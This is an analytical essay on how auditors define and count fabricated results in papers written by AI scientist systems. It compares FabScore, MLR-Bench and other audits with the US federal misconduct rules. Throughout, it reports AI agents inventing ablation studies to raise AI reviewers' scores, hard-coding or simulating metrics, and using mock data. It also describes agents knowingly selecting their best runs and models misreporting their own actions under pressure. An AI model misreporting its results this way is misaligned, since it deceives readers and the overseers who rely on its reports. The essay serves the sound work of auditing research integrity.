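# Operational definitions for counting fabricated results in AI-generated research papers

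## What fabrication means and which records an audit checks

An AI scientist system is software built on large language models that plans experiments, runs them and writes a paper about the results with little or no human help. As these systems have spread, research groups have begun to audit their papers by comparing the results with the code, data and logs behind them and counting those that look fabricated. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, reports rates from 0.4% of claims in one system's papers to 81.5% of papers in a group of rejected conference submissions.

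Some of that spread reflects real differences between systems. But 0.4% is a share of claims and 81.5% is a share of papers, and other auditors also disagree about what counts as fabricated. An operational definition, a written rule that lets different auditors decide the same case the same way, would make such rates easier to compare. To write one, an auditor has to know how AI systems produce these papers and which files exist to check them against.

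### From idea to manuscript

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system as a single loop of idea generation, coding, experiments, analysis and writing. The language model chooses a question and writes a program to answer it. A computer runs the program, which saves its output to files. The model reads the output, often changes the program and tries again, and finally drafts a manuscript with tables and figures.

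Nothing in this sequence guarantees that the manuscript agrees with the files. A printed number looks the same whether the model copied it from a log, a macro in the manuscript's source text inserted it from a saved value, or the model simply wrote a plausible figure.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine AI agents 15 published scientific papers, along with each paper's code and data and a direction for follow-up research proposed by one of its authors. The agents had no time limit and could check and improve their work on each paper in up to five rounds. Each of the 135 submissions consisted of a paper, its code and the execution logs. Generating them took 1,942.81 hours, which works out to about 14 hours each.

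Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, later used the public release of these submissions to trace reported numbers to their origins. Each folder in the release holds the manuscript's source text and PDF, the code, configuration files, logs and every result file the agent wrote. Some agents' folders also include a transcript of the whole session. Auditors elsewhere usually have less to work with. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

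In one of the *Into the Unknown* papers, an agent reports that a half-chain entropy, a quantity from quantum physics, rises to 0.8749 bits. This is a claim, meaning one checkable statement of a result, usually a single number with the quantity it describes. The number should come from a run, which is one execution of the experiment code with its settings, logs and outputs. The files that the work left behind (code, data, logs, saved metrics, configuration files) are its artifacts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found an output file among them that recorded "half_chain_entropy_bits" as 0.87487, which rounds to the number in the paper. A reported number's provenance is the recorded link to the run that produced it.

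Finding a reported value in an agent's files is not enough to establish its provenance. In another paper from the same collection, an agent reports a score of 0.1000 for a model that processes sensor data. The value 0.1000 occurs 24 times in that agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting, and the human annotators concluded that the value belonged to something other than the reported score.

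### The federal definitions

Universities and funders had a definition of fabrication long before AI systems wrote papers. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the research misconduct rules for biomedical and behavioral research supported by Public Health Service agencies such as the National Institutes of Health. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) contains the current rules, which revise 42 CFR Part 93. Institutions must follow them for allegations received on or after January 1, 2026.

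HHS defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them," as when a researcher fills in a table without doing the experiment. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that "the research is not accurately represented in the research record." Dropping unwelcome measurements from an experiment that was done is an example. The research record includes raw data, notebooks, manuscripts and journal articles.

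Neither act is enough by itself for a finding of misconduct. HHS excludes honest error and differences of opinion, and the current text in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, sets three conditions for a finding. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence must make the allegation more likely true than not.

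A person acts intentionally when they aim to carry out the act, and knowingly when they are aware that they are doing it. Neither requires a wish to deceive anyone. A person acts recklessly when they are indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. HHS also proposed a definition of honest error but removed it after commenters objected that it did not make the rule clearer, so the final rule excludes honest error without defining it.

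None of this applies directly to an AI system, because HHS defines the respondent, the party who answers an allegation, as an individual. A person who submits a paper that software wrote could presumably be a respondent.

### What auditors of AI papers mean by the word

Five projects matter most for the published rates and for the definitions behind them:

- FabScore is the method of Chen and colleagues, in which a coding agent reads, and if necessary runs, the code behind each reported result.
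- MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from some of the same researchers, found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases its team inspected, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarize it.
- *Into the Unknown* relies on an AI judge with an integrity rubric, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed it.
- *Beyond fabrication* is a claim-tracing study with human labels for 256 numbers from the *Into the Unknown* papers.
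- ScientistOne, by Meng and colleagues (2026), belongs to a group of systems that attach explicit evidence to their claims, in the description of Ding and colleagues.

When these auditors use the word "fabrication", they mostly leave state of mind out of the definition. Chen and colleagues define a fabrication as a discrepancy, either between the method in the paper and the code, or between the reported results and those that the code produces. This definition also covers much of what HHS would call falsification and some of what it would call honest error. Of the 1,174 claims in their category of "experiment fabrication", an AI classifier attributed 24.0% to formulas or metrics that produce incorrect values and another 3.5% to bugs in the code. A person who made the same mistakes innocently would not have committed misconduct under the federal rule.

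Lee and colleagues use stronger language, calling the 114 failing submissions "not honest". But their verdict rests on rubric questions that an agent can fail through carelessness, such as whether the numbers trace to the logs and whether the method in the paper matches the code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use the word "fabrication" most sparingly. Their annotators mark a number as "not found" when no available file supports it. This label comes with an explicit warning that it is not a finding of fabrication, because the agent may have computed the value and never saved it.

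### Should intent count?

An audit meant to measure how far people can rely on these papers should count every result that no experiment produced, regardless of intent. A human analyst can answer questions about a report, but people who read an agent's report often never see the code or logs behind it. If a company adopts a method because of such a result, the harm is the same whether the number came from a forgotten placeholder or the system invented it to please.

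Intent is also hard to establish. *State of Mind* (2026), the Office of Research Integrity's guidance for institutions that investigate misconduct, lists the respondent's state of mind among the most challenging issues investigators face, even though they can read a researcher's emails, compare successive drafts and interview witnesses. An auditor can question a language model too, but its answer is weak evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite 2023 studies by Turpin, Lanham and their co-authors for the point that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. An audit is also unlikely to settle whether a model has intentions at all, in the sense that the federal rule assumes. Two auditors can agree much more easily on whether a file contains the value 0.87487 than on what a model meant.

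One argument for testing intent is that the cause of a wrong number determines the remedy. Correcting the code fixes a bug, but it doesn't stop a model from filling empty table cells with plausible values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly separate an accuracy that the agent never computed from one that it computed with a different seed, data split or model. These call for different responses, and a single label hides the difference. But this distinction concerns where the number came from, and an auditor with good records can often draw it without judging the agent's state of mind. People who want an intent test seem largely to want finer categories of origin.

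The objection that the word accuses someone is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues include 54 submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the primary author, and people helped produce those papers. When an audit marks such a paper as containing fabrications, their colleagues may well read the label as a charge of misconduct, although the audit has established only a mismatch. But it isn't safe to assume that every mismatch is innocent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Scheurer and co-authors in which language models strategically misreported their own actions under pressure.

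On balance, intent is better left out of the count, provided that auditors always state whose definition of "fabricated" they are using. Evidence about whether a fabrication was knowing is still worth recording in a separate column.

### Traces of knowledge

Some of that evidence is direct. In one Agents4Science submission, the text reports a 15–30% relative improvement in F1-score, a standard measure of classification performance, on real datasets. Chen and colleagues found no such comparison in the repository. The scores are hard-coded, and a comment in the code describes the data as synthetic and "for demonstration". In another submission, the text reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the share of episodes that reach the goal. The evaluation script starts from a fixed rate of 0.85 and adds random noise, and whoever wrote it would have known that it does not count episodes.

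Transcripts can also show whether agents were aware of what they were doing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen, in which agents trained many near-identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all. The transcripts showed that the agents were aware of the practice.

However, auditors can easily read too much into a comment. A programmer, human or otherwise, may write "for demonstration" above a placeholder and expect to replace it later. In some systems, one component writes the code and another writes the manuscript, and a person may edit the text afterwards, so knowledge at the coding stage does not establish knowledge at the writing stage. To establish that link, an auditor would need to see whether the comment was part of the model's input when it wrote the sentence about real datasets,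 which is usually impossible without a transcript.

A few of the indirect tests used for human researchers also work for AI systems without any theory of machine minds. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) advises investigators to check whether a problem is a single occurrence or part of a pattern, and whether most of the errors changed the data to fit the hypothesis. An auditor of an AI paper can do something similar by counting how many of the wrong numbers favor the paper's own method. Random errors should sometimes favor the method and sometimes hurt it. A lopsided count can still be innocent, because a system that investigates bad results and accepts good ones will keep more of the bugs that make its results look better.

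Recklessness applies less well to AI agents. Lee and colleagues told the agents in advance that every number in the paper had to trace to a log entry, so an agent that ignored this broke a rule it had been given. Breaking a rule would not be enough to show that a human respondent was reckless. The Office of Research Integrity requires that the person knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism under the particular circumstances, and a departure from accepted practice does not by itself prove that knowledge.

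### Five choices in any operational definition

An auditor who sets intent aside must still decide what to count, what to check it against, what conflict is enough to call a result fabricated, how to treat missing evidence, and who judges. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use partly similar categories to compare evaluations in this field: target, evidence source, evaluator, metric and validity boundary (the conditions under which a conclusion holds). A count of fabrications also needs explicit rules for conflicts and missing evidence, because those rules determine which cases are counted as fabricated.

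Auditors mainly choose between counting claims and counting papers. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that an auditor labels fabricated, and the paper-level rate is the share of papers with at least one such claim. For the same 30 papers from a system called FARS, Chen and colleagues report a claim-level rate of 0.4% and a paper-level rate of 10.0%. An auditor also has to define which statements qualify as claims. Chen and colleagues include figure labels, while Alfaqeeh and colleagues exclude whole numbers, reasoning that most are counts, indices or years.

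An audit can use the paper alone. Statcheck, a tool from psychology, recomputes p-values from the test statistics reported in a paper. It can catch a number that is inconsistent with the other reported numbers, but not a consistent set of invented ones. Saved result files allow a stronger check, though the auditor must decide which files count. Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept only files that a program wrote as output. They exclude the agent's notes because a number written there is not evidence that an experiment produced it. Chen and colleagues also rerun the code when reading it is inconclusive. Transcripts also show how the agent chose among its results.

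Auditors first have to decide how much rounding to allow before they count a mismatch as a conflict. Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept a match if the stored value rounds to the reported one, and they treat 8.04% and 0.0804 as the same number. More importantly, auditors have to decide whether the method must match as well as the number. Suppose the script behind the 85.5% success rate had saved its random output to a results file. The paper would match that file, but an auditor who read the script would find a contradicted claim, meaning one that conflicts with something visible in the code, data or logs. Audits also differ in how many failures they allow in a whole paper, and under the strict grading of Lee and colleagues, a single failed item on the integrity rubric fails the submission.

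The auditors disagree most sharply about missing evidence. If the agent had deleted the file with the entropy value of 0.87487, the claim would be unsupported, with no matching source in the artifacts. If nothing contradicted it either, it would be unverifiable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues would label it "not found" and stop there. Chen and colleagues would try to run the code and, if that failed, would record insufficient evidence, which they distinguish from fabrication. Lee and colleagues define integrity as freedom from "fabrication or unverifiable claims", so they would count the missing evidence against the submission. Under the federal rule, according to the eCFR, failure to provide records is evidence of misconduct if the researcher claims to have them and refuses to hand them over. HHS leaves institutions free to draw adverse inferences in other circumstances.

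How an auditor counts unverifiable claims can greatly change the reported rate. Chen and colleagues labelled 21.2% of 6,978 claims fabricated and a further 28.8% unverifiable. An auditor who counted both groups as failures would report a rate of 50.0% for the same papers (calculated from their figures).

A university investigating a person may convene a committee of experts, while most audits of AI papers rely on another AI system, sometimes with people checking a sample of its verdicts. The choice of judge affects the result even when the written rule stays the same. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions with a different model and software setup but the same prompt and rubric, twice as many passed.

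## Numbers with no supporting run

If a paper reports an accuracy of 91.4% and an auditor cannot find that value in the files, the language model may have invented it while writing. It is also possible that a script computed the number and printed it without saving it, that a later run overwrote the file, or that the code and logs exist but nobody released them. The auditor cannot tell which of these happened from the available files.

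All of these numbers are unsupported claims, and unless something contradicts them they are also unverifiable, though most people would call only the invented number a fabrication. How an audit codes such claims matters a great deal because they are so common. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, unverifiable claims outnumber fabricated ones.

### What the files can settle

An auditor can rarely prove from missing files that a number was invented, because a run may have produced it and left no record. But if a transcript covers an agent's whole session, and 91.4% first appears in a draft with no earlier command that could have produced it, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the agent made it up. An auditor who has only the final folder should label the number "unsupported". An impossible value, such as a probability above 1, is easier to catch but doesn't prove invention either, since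 faulty code can also output one.

If a system computed a number but did not save it, the auditor can often run the code again. If a paper reports 91.4% and a rerun with the same settings gives the same number, the claim is supported. A result of 90.9% is harder to interpret, because many training procedures involve random choices, and nobody should expect exactly the same number without the original random seed. Rerunning the code is therefore better at confirming a number than at showing that it was fabricated.

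Some unsaved numbers are calculated from other results rather than produced by a run. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoResearchClaw* that their AI scientist system of that name outperforms an earlier one, AI Scientist v2, by 54.7%. That figure is the percentage increase between two benchmark scores, from 0.419 to 0.648. An auditor who searched the experiment outputs for 54.7 would probably not find it, although the number is sound. AI systems also report such numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 numbers from one agent that their automatic checker could not trace, some turned out to be values that the agent had computed while writing and had not saved to any file. The six numbers that their annotators marked "not found" also seem to include a few of this kind. An operational definition should count a derived number as supported if the auditor can recompute it from saved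 values using the operation that the paper describes.

If the code or logs exist but nobody released them, the auditor can ask for them. There are ordinary reasons to withhold files, since data may be confidential and saved models can be too large to upload. If only the logs are missing, rerunning the code may still show whether the number is real. If the code is missing too and the request gets no answer, the auditor cannot tell whether the number came from an unreleased run or was invented.

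Failing to find a supporting run is stronger evidence that none took place when the records are more complete. It is weak evidence if the search covered a partial repository assembled after the work was over, and much stronger if it covered a folder that a system filled automatically during every run.

### Ablation studies that nobody ran

The developers of an AI scientist system have its complete records, so they can sometimes recognize a fabrication that an outside auditor could not. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. The system starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper about the result. AI reviewers then comment on the draft, and a writing agent revises it. The system repeats this cycle of feedback and revision three times.

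The AI reviewers often complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove or vary one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The writing agent could not run new experiments at this stage. Miyai and colleagues found that it often added invented ablation studies to the paper instead, and the review score went up. The reviewers read only the manuscript, so they could not tell that the studies were invented. A person had to check the result files to find out.

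The developers first gave the writing agent the instruction "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS" for cases where a reviewer asked for an experiment or comparison that it did not have. The agent still tended to invent results unless it also had enough correct information about the experiments that the system had run, so the developers gave it structured summaries of each experiment's settings and outcomes. They consider the summaries the more important remedy. It makes sense that the summaries helped, because an agent with little real material for a section on ablations can obey the instruction only by leaving the section thin, which is what the reviewer complained about.

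The developers compared three finished papers with the code and results. Despite the instruction, at least two of the papers described auxiliary experiments that were never run. These were also the better papers, since one of the developers had picked each from six candidates. For one of the three starting papers, the developers found more invented values and claims in candidates that had higher review scores than the one they had picked.

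Miyai and colleagues say that the invention happened often but do not count the cases, and they describe no controlled comparison of the two remedies. The coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so newer systems may behave differently. Still, the case shows that entirely invented experiments occur, and that a plain prohibition did not prevent them in this system.

An outside auditor would have found it hard to reach the same conclusion. The folder would contain scripts and results for the real ablations and nothing for the invented ones, but it would look much the same if the agent had run those ablations and someone had left their scripts and output out of the release.

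### How FabScore reaches a verdict

FabScore works from a paper and any code its authors released. A coding agent (Claude Code in the main evaluation) carries out the method in four stages.

The agent first extracts the claims by listing every numerical value in the tables, each figure by its label, and every numerical result in the text of the results or experiments section. It leaves out captions, settings such as the batch size, vague statements such as "significant improvement", and any number in the text that a table already contains. It therefore misses an invented number that appears only in the abstract. For the 144 papers that Chen and colleagues examined, this produced 6,978 claims, or about 48 per paper.

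The second stage is static analysis, in which the agent reads the paper and the repository without running anything. If the paper names one model and the code implements another, the code contradicts the claim. If a saved results file contains the reported value and the code matches the description, the claim is verified. For figures, the agent has to find the data behind the plot or regenerate it, because a finished image in the repository does not count as support. Claims that remain open go to the next stage if the repository has code that could plausibly test them.

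The agent then executes the code, running the smallest command that would test each claim in turn. If an intermediate file is missing, it must try to recreate the file with the repository's own scripts before it judges the claim, and it may not change the source code. This stage lets FabScore recover some of the numbers that a system computed but never saved, though not all. Chen and colleagues used a single graphics processor and give long execution times as one reason claims remain unverifiable.

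Finally, each claim receives one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | When the agent gives it | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Code analysis or execution supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data the paper describes | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported value differs from the one the code produces | 3.0% |
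| No code files | The agent can locate no relevant code | 28.8%, together with the next verdict |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant material exists, but not enough to decide | (included above) |

A claim can have more than one thing wrong with it. The code may use synthetic data in place of a real dataset, compute the metric incorrectly, and save a value that differs from the one in the paper. FabScore gives such a claim only one label, based on the earliest failure in the experimental sequence of data, experiment, and result, so this one would be a data fabrication.

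The priority order does not change the overall fabrication rate, because each claim counts only once in any case, but it does affect the breakdown. The 3.0% for result fabrication covers only claims where the agent found no earlier conflict in the data or the procedure, so reported numbers may disagree with the saved results more often than that.

### Why missing code is not enough

If the implementation, the setting or the results for a claim are completely absent from the repository, FabScore's instructions require the agent to choose "no code files" or "insufficient evidence". The agent may call the claim a data or experiment fabrication only if it finds "concrete, visible code or artifacts that explicitly contradict the paper".

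Unverifiable claims receive one of two verdicts. If the agent can find neither code for the claim nor any output from it, the verdict is "no code files". If it finds a saved file with the right numbers but no script that could have produced them, the verdict is "insufficient evidence". This distinction would help separate unreleased work from invented work, but the published breakdown combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how many of the roughly 2,000 unverifiable claims were marked "no code files".

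As an exception to this rule, FabScore counts a claim as fabricated if a paper says its data or model came from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing both, but no dataset or model of that name has ever existed there. If the item once existed but has since disappeared, the agent may record insufficient evidence instead. The exception is reasonable because a name missing from a public catalogue is stronger evidence than a file missing from one author's partial folder. It also has little effect on the total, because the categories for non-existent or wrong dataset names and for unavailable models and datasets together contain about 66 claims, or under 1% of the 6,978 (calculated from the published percentages).

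The instructions also require the agent, during execution, to treat a corrupted dataset file as data fabrication, which is harder to defend. A file can become corrupted during an upload, and a damaged file doesn't contradict anything in the paper. "Insufficient evidence" would fit the general rule better.

The main argument for the rule is that files can be missing for many innocent reasons, and an auditor who ignores those reasons will accuse people wrongly. AI judges seem prone to this mistake. When Chen and colleagues tried Codex as the coding agent, its most common error was to report experiment fabrication where human reviewers saw only insufficient evidence.

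The main argument against this rule is that it treats the most complete inventions leniently. The ablation studies that the writing agent made up have no script and no output, so FabScore would most likely file them under "no code files" and leave them out of the fabrication rate. If the agent had written a script that printed the made-up scores, FabScore would have called the same numbers experiment fabrication. An author who deleted that script before releasing the repository would lower the paper's fabrication rate. The rule also doesn't cover papers without code, because Chen and colleagues sampled only papers with available code.

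Calling every unsupported number a fabrication would be a poor fix for this weakness, because the label would be false in an unknown share of cases. It is better to keep the rule and always publish the unverifiable share next to the fabrication rate. Deleting a script then moves a claim from the fabrication rate to the unverifiable share, so the paper gains much less from the deletion.

### Rejecting the draft instead

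AutoResearchClaw applies nearly the opposite rule while the paper is still being written. As the experiments run, the system builds a registry of every value they produce. For each experimental condition, the registry holds the mean, the standard deviation and the measurements from individual seeds. The system gives the writing agent tables already filled in from the registry, which the agent can read but not change.

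After the draft is written, a separate program extracts every number and looks for a match in the registry under the same experimental condition. Liu and colleagues call the abstract, experiments and results sections "strict". If a number in a strict section has no match, the system rejects the whole document. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder. The system can therefore reject a paper because evidence for a number is missing, even if no evidence contradicts it.

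A developer can justify counting missing evidence against a paper more easily than an outside auditor can. The developer's system controls its own records, so a result missing from the registry is unlikely to come from a run whose file somebody forgot to release. A mistake also does less harm, because it leads to a rejected draft rather than a public statement that a paper contains fabrications. The *Into the Unknown* audit, which also counts missing evidence against a submission, falls in between, because its judge was an outsider but could inspect the agents' working folders.

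Liu and colleagues tested the registry's contribution by running the system with and without it on ten topics, making three attempts at each and keeping the best-scoring paper for each topic. Three of the ten papers reached the score they treat as acceptance with the registry, and five reached it without. But they inspected those five by hand and found that three contained values absent from any measurement record. Ten topics are too few for a reliable rate, and the developers audited their own system. Still, counting only accepted papers would have made the registry look harmful.

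In a separate experiment with 70 runs under different amounts of human involvement, 13 runs produced no valid paper. The strict rule stopped 11 of these at the drafting stage, where the system blocks writing if there are no usable measurements. Some of the stopped runs lacked a software package, some could not load a dataset, and others had a design too large for the time available. The developers consider the block correct as a safety check, but they would prefer a draft that states what went wrong. An audit should not count these stopped runs as fabrication, since the system never reported a result.

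Derived numbers may also be a problem. Liu and colleagues describe the registry as holding means, standard deviations and seed measurements. On a literal reading, the program would reject a percentage improvement that the writing agent correctly calculated from two registered means. A rule of this kind should include a step that recomputes derived values.

A match in the registry can show that a number came from a run, but somebody still has to check whether the run was any good. In one run, AutoResearchClaw compared eight methods of cross-validation, a technique for estimating how well a model will perform on new data. Bias and variance were exactly zero for all eight. The zeros were real logged measurements, so the paper passed the numerical check, even though the results could not show which method was better.

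### What the rule does to the overall rate

Chen and colleagues report a fabrication rate of 21.2%, which is best read as the share of claims that the available evidence contradicted. Unverifiable claims stay in the denominator, so the calculation in effect counts them as not fabricated.

An auditor could instead report the share of fabrications among only the claims that FabScore could settle, which is 21.2 divided by 71.2, or 29.8% (calculated from the FabScore figures). This share is accurate for the whole collection only if the unverifiable claims contain fabrications at the same rate, which is doubtful. Invented experiments leave no code behind, which would raise the fabrication rate among unverifiable claims, but that group also includes honest experiments that take too long to run.

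FabScore did not verify 50.0% of the claims. This figure is an upper limit on the fabrication rate because it counts every claim that is unverifiable due to missing files as fabricated.

The same 6,978 verdicts can yield a rate of 21.2%, 29.8% or 50.0% without the auditor judging any claim differently.

### When the rule changes the ranking

The missing-evidence rule can affect some groups' rates much more than others, because the share of unverifiable claims varies widely between groups. In the papers accepted at Agents4Science, 68.5% of claims were unverifiable, compared with 16.5% in the rejected ones. The 27 accepted papers account for about five in six of all the unverifiable claims in the audit (calculated from the published shares and claim counts).

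The table shows the result of applying each rule to the five groups. The first column adds up the three kinds of fabrication that Chen and colleagues report for each group, and the other two columns are calculated from their published shares.

| Group of papers | Fabricated, as published | Unverifiable claims left out | Unverifiable claims counted as fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
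| Agents4Science, accepted | 11.7% | 37.1% | 80.2% |
| AI Scientist | 13.9% | 14.4% | 17.5% |
| MLR-Agent | 50.9% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 53.6% | 64.1% | 70.1% |

In the published figures, 11.7% of claims in accepted papers are fabricated, compared with 53.6% in rejected papers. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that papers with more fabrication are less likely to be accepted. If unverifiable claims count as fabricated, the order reverses and the accepted papers have the highest rate in the table, at 80.2% compared with 70.1% for the rejected papers. Excluding unverifiable claims considerably narrows the published gap but does not reverse the order.

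If FabScore's other verdicts are right, the true rate could be anywhere from 11.7% to 80.2% for the accepted papers and from 53.6% to 70.1% for the rejected ones. The second range falls entirely inside the first, so the verdicts alone do not establish which group contains more fabrication.

For the accepted papers to have the larger share of fabricated claims, more than 61% of their unverifiable claims would have to be fabricated, even if none of those in the rejected papers were. If the proportion were the same in both groups, it would have to exceed about 81%. Of the claims FabScore could settle in the accepted papers, 37% were fabricated. Both thresholds are much higher than that, so the accepted papers probably do contain a smaller share of fabricated claims. But the published gap of 42 percentage points depends heavily on the rule and is likely to be too large.

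Other comparisons are much less secure. The accepted papers' published rate is also slightly lower than that of AI Scientist, an early automated system that works from prepared code templates. Almost all of AI Scientist's claims could be checked, so its rate cannot exceed 17.5% under any of these rules. The accepted papers would exceed that figure if about 9% of their unverifiable claims were fabricated, and it would be surprising if the true proportion were lower. FARS, in contrast, would still have the lowest rate in the table even if all its unverifiable claims were fabricated, because they make up only 1.7% of its total.

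## Simulated data, hard-coded values and experiments that differ from the description

The run that produced a reported number may not be the experiment that the paper describes. The script may have printed a fixed value, tested the method on invented data, used a wrong formula, or trained a model for 320 epochs (passes through the training data) when the paper gives 400. In each case a saved file can hold the reported number, so an auditor who only searches the results files will find nothing wrong.

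One way to rank these cases is by how much the reported number depends on the described experiment. A hard-coded accuracy does not depend on it at all. A score on invented data depends on the method but not on the real cases the method was meant to handle. A wrong formula distorts a real measurement, but someone can often recalculate the correct value from the saved outputs. The result after 320 epochs is a real measurement from an experiment slightly different from the one described.

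A result is a stand-in if it comes from simulated data, random numbers or hard-coded values but an author presents it as the result of the described experiment.

### Random or hard-coded values in place of a metric

The 85.5% success rate from Agents4Science clearly fits the federal definition of fabrication, because the evaluation script added random noise to 0.85 instead of counting successes.

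Rerunning the code won't reveal that a result is simulated or hard-coded. A script that prints 0.85 plus noise will print much the same number every time, and exactly the same number if it fixes the random seed. Somebody has to read the script, so Chen and colleagues tell FabScore's coding agent to look for code that bypasses the model and returns a fixed number, or that generates the metric with a random-number function. Either counts as experiment fabrication.

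A constant in the code does not by itself show that a result was fabricated. Researchers often type a competitor's published score into a plotting script so that it appears in a chart, and this is fine if the paper gives the source. Lee and colleagues limit their category to "hard-coded results presented as computed". They found such results in two of the 135 *Into the Unknown* submissions, one from Kimi K3 and one from GLM-5.3, both open-weight models.

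Partial simulations are harder to classify. FabScore's category for simulated or hard-coded values covers any key part of an experiment that a program replaces, including the interaction between people and an AI system. If a paper describes a study with human volunteers but a program simulated them, the scores may still depend on the quality of the method.

An auditor can check whether the score depends on the method by replacing the method, in a copy of the code, with one that should fail, such as random answers, and rerunning the evaluation. If the score hardly changes, the number is made up. If it drops sharply, the evaluation measures something, and the problem is that the paper describes simulated volunteers as real ones. The number is still a stand-in result, but it is closer to a score on mock data than to a hard-coded 0.85.

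### Mock data in place of a real dataset

With mock data, the method runs and the code actually computes the score, but the program generated the examples itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI systems generate mock data to complete a task when they cannot find the data they need.

Fabrication seems a better label for this than falsification, even though an experiment did take place and only the materials changed. Readers take a score on a named medical dataset as evidence about real patients, and the run used no data from real patients. Falsification fits better if the code uses real data but less of it than the paper describes. FabScore's instructions, however, also classify this kind of mismatch as data fabrication, for example when a paper describes a dataset of 10 samples as having 1,000.

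Some results are hard to classify as either simulated data or hard-coded values. FabScore labels the claimed 15–30% improvement in F1-score from Agents4Science a data fabrication. But the F1-scores are hard-coded, so no method ran on any data, real or synthetic. In the severity order used here, the claim belongs with the hard-coded values. An auditor who counts all stand-in results together does not have to choose between the two categories.

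Mock data seems to occur mainly in papers by systems that have to find their own datasets. The published counts imply that about 72 of FabScore's 99 data fabrications come from the 30 papers by MLR-Agent, which starts without a code template. None come from the papers by AI Scientist, which works with fixed datasets.

### What the 80% in MLR-Bench counts

MLR-Agent comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project that produced one of the most quoted figures in this field. Hui Chen led both *MLR-Bench* and FabScore. *MLR-Bench* collected 201 research tasks from workshops at three large machine-learning conferences. In MLR-Agent, a language model develops an idea and a proposal, the coding agent Claude Code runs the experiments, and a language model writes the paper.

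An automated judge called MLR-Judge then grades the work. Its two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score each output separately against a rubric, and the final score is the average of the two. For the experiments, the judge also examines the execution log.

The team used the 201 tasks mainly to test ideas and proposals. To limit costs, it ran experiments on only ten suitable tasks, picked by hand. MLR-Judge found that in eight of these ten, Claude Code's reported results came from "synthesized or placeholder data rather than actual execution". This matches the abstract's 80% figure for "fabricated or invalidated experimental results", though the analysis uses the phrase "unvalidated experimental results".

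A fabricated result is made up, an invalidated one has turned out to be wrong, and an unvalidated one lacks confirmation. "Fabricated" best fits the description of the eight tasks. The 80% is therefore the share of tasks in which an AI judge found stand-in results from one coding agent running a 2025 model, and ten tasks are too few for a precise percentage.

Ten human experts rated the papers on clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality. Their scores differed from MLR-Judge's by about as much as they differed from each other. This supports using MLR-Judge for scoring, but it does not test whether the judge can recognize a made-up result.

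A second analysis in *MLR-Bench* distinguishes "faked experimental results", where the data or outcomes are made up or the experiment never happened, from "hallucinated methodology", where the paper describes a technique that the code does not implement. Two AI judges looked for these and other errors in papers that MLR-Agent and AI Scientist v2 wrote on the same ten tasks, and human annotators then checked the evidence. For both systems, each problem appeared in more than half of the tasks, and almost all of the AI Scientist v2 papers had both.

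The human check makes it much more likely that stand-in results were common in these systems. It also shows why it is useful to label fabricated results and inaccurate method descriptions separately, since a paper that describes reinforcement learning when the code uses none may still report numbers from a real run.

### Wrong formulas and bugs

FabScore counts a wrong formula as experiment fabrication, although it is usually an honest error. Chen and colleagues list a wrong F1-score formula and an incorrect confidence interval among their reasons. Their instructions also mention a wrong default output folder that mixes results from different runs.

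A score calculated with the wrong formula still comes from an experiment that took place and produced real output. If the system saved its predictions, somebody can apply the right formula and publish a correction, which isn't possible with a hard-coded score because there is nothing to recalculate. An audit should report formula errors as incorrect results, separately from fabrications.

If a metric has a faulty formula that returns a high score whatever the method does, the metric works much like a hard-coded value. The auditor can expose it with the same test, by swapping in a method that should fail. The label should depend on how the author presents the score and whether there is evidence that someone noticed the problem.

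FabScore's category for bugs may include invented numbers. The AI classifier that sorted the claims had instructions to use this category when the code crashes or silently fails before it produces valid results, "so the reported numbers could not have come from running this code". The numbers may have come from an earlier version of the code that worked, or the model may have invented them. An auditor who cannot tell should call the claim unsupported rather than treat it as a simple programming mistake, because a bug doesn't explain where the number came from.

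### Changed settings and skipped steps

The example with 400 and 320 epochs comes from the *Into the Unknown* judge's written justifications, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues analyzed. In other submissions, an agent reported ten random seeds but ran nine, described an "identical schedule" for conditions with different schedules, or described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied.

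Under the federal definitions, a misstatement of this kind would be falsification if made knowingly and an error otherwise. The explanation is often innocent. For instance, a configuration file may set a maximum of 400 epochs, but training may stop at 320 because the model is no longer improving. An agent that writes its methods section from the configuration file will then wrongly report 400.

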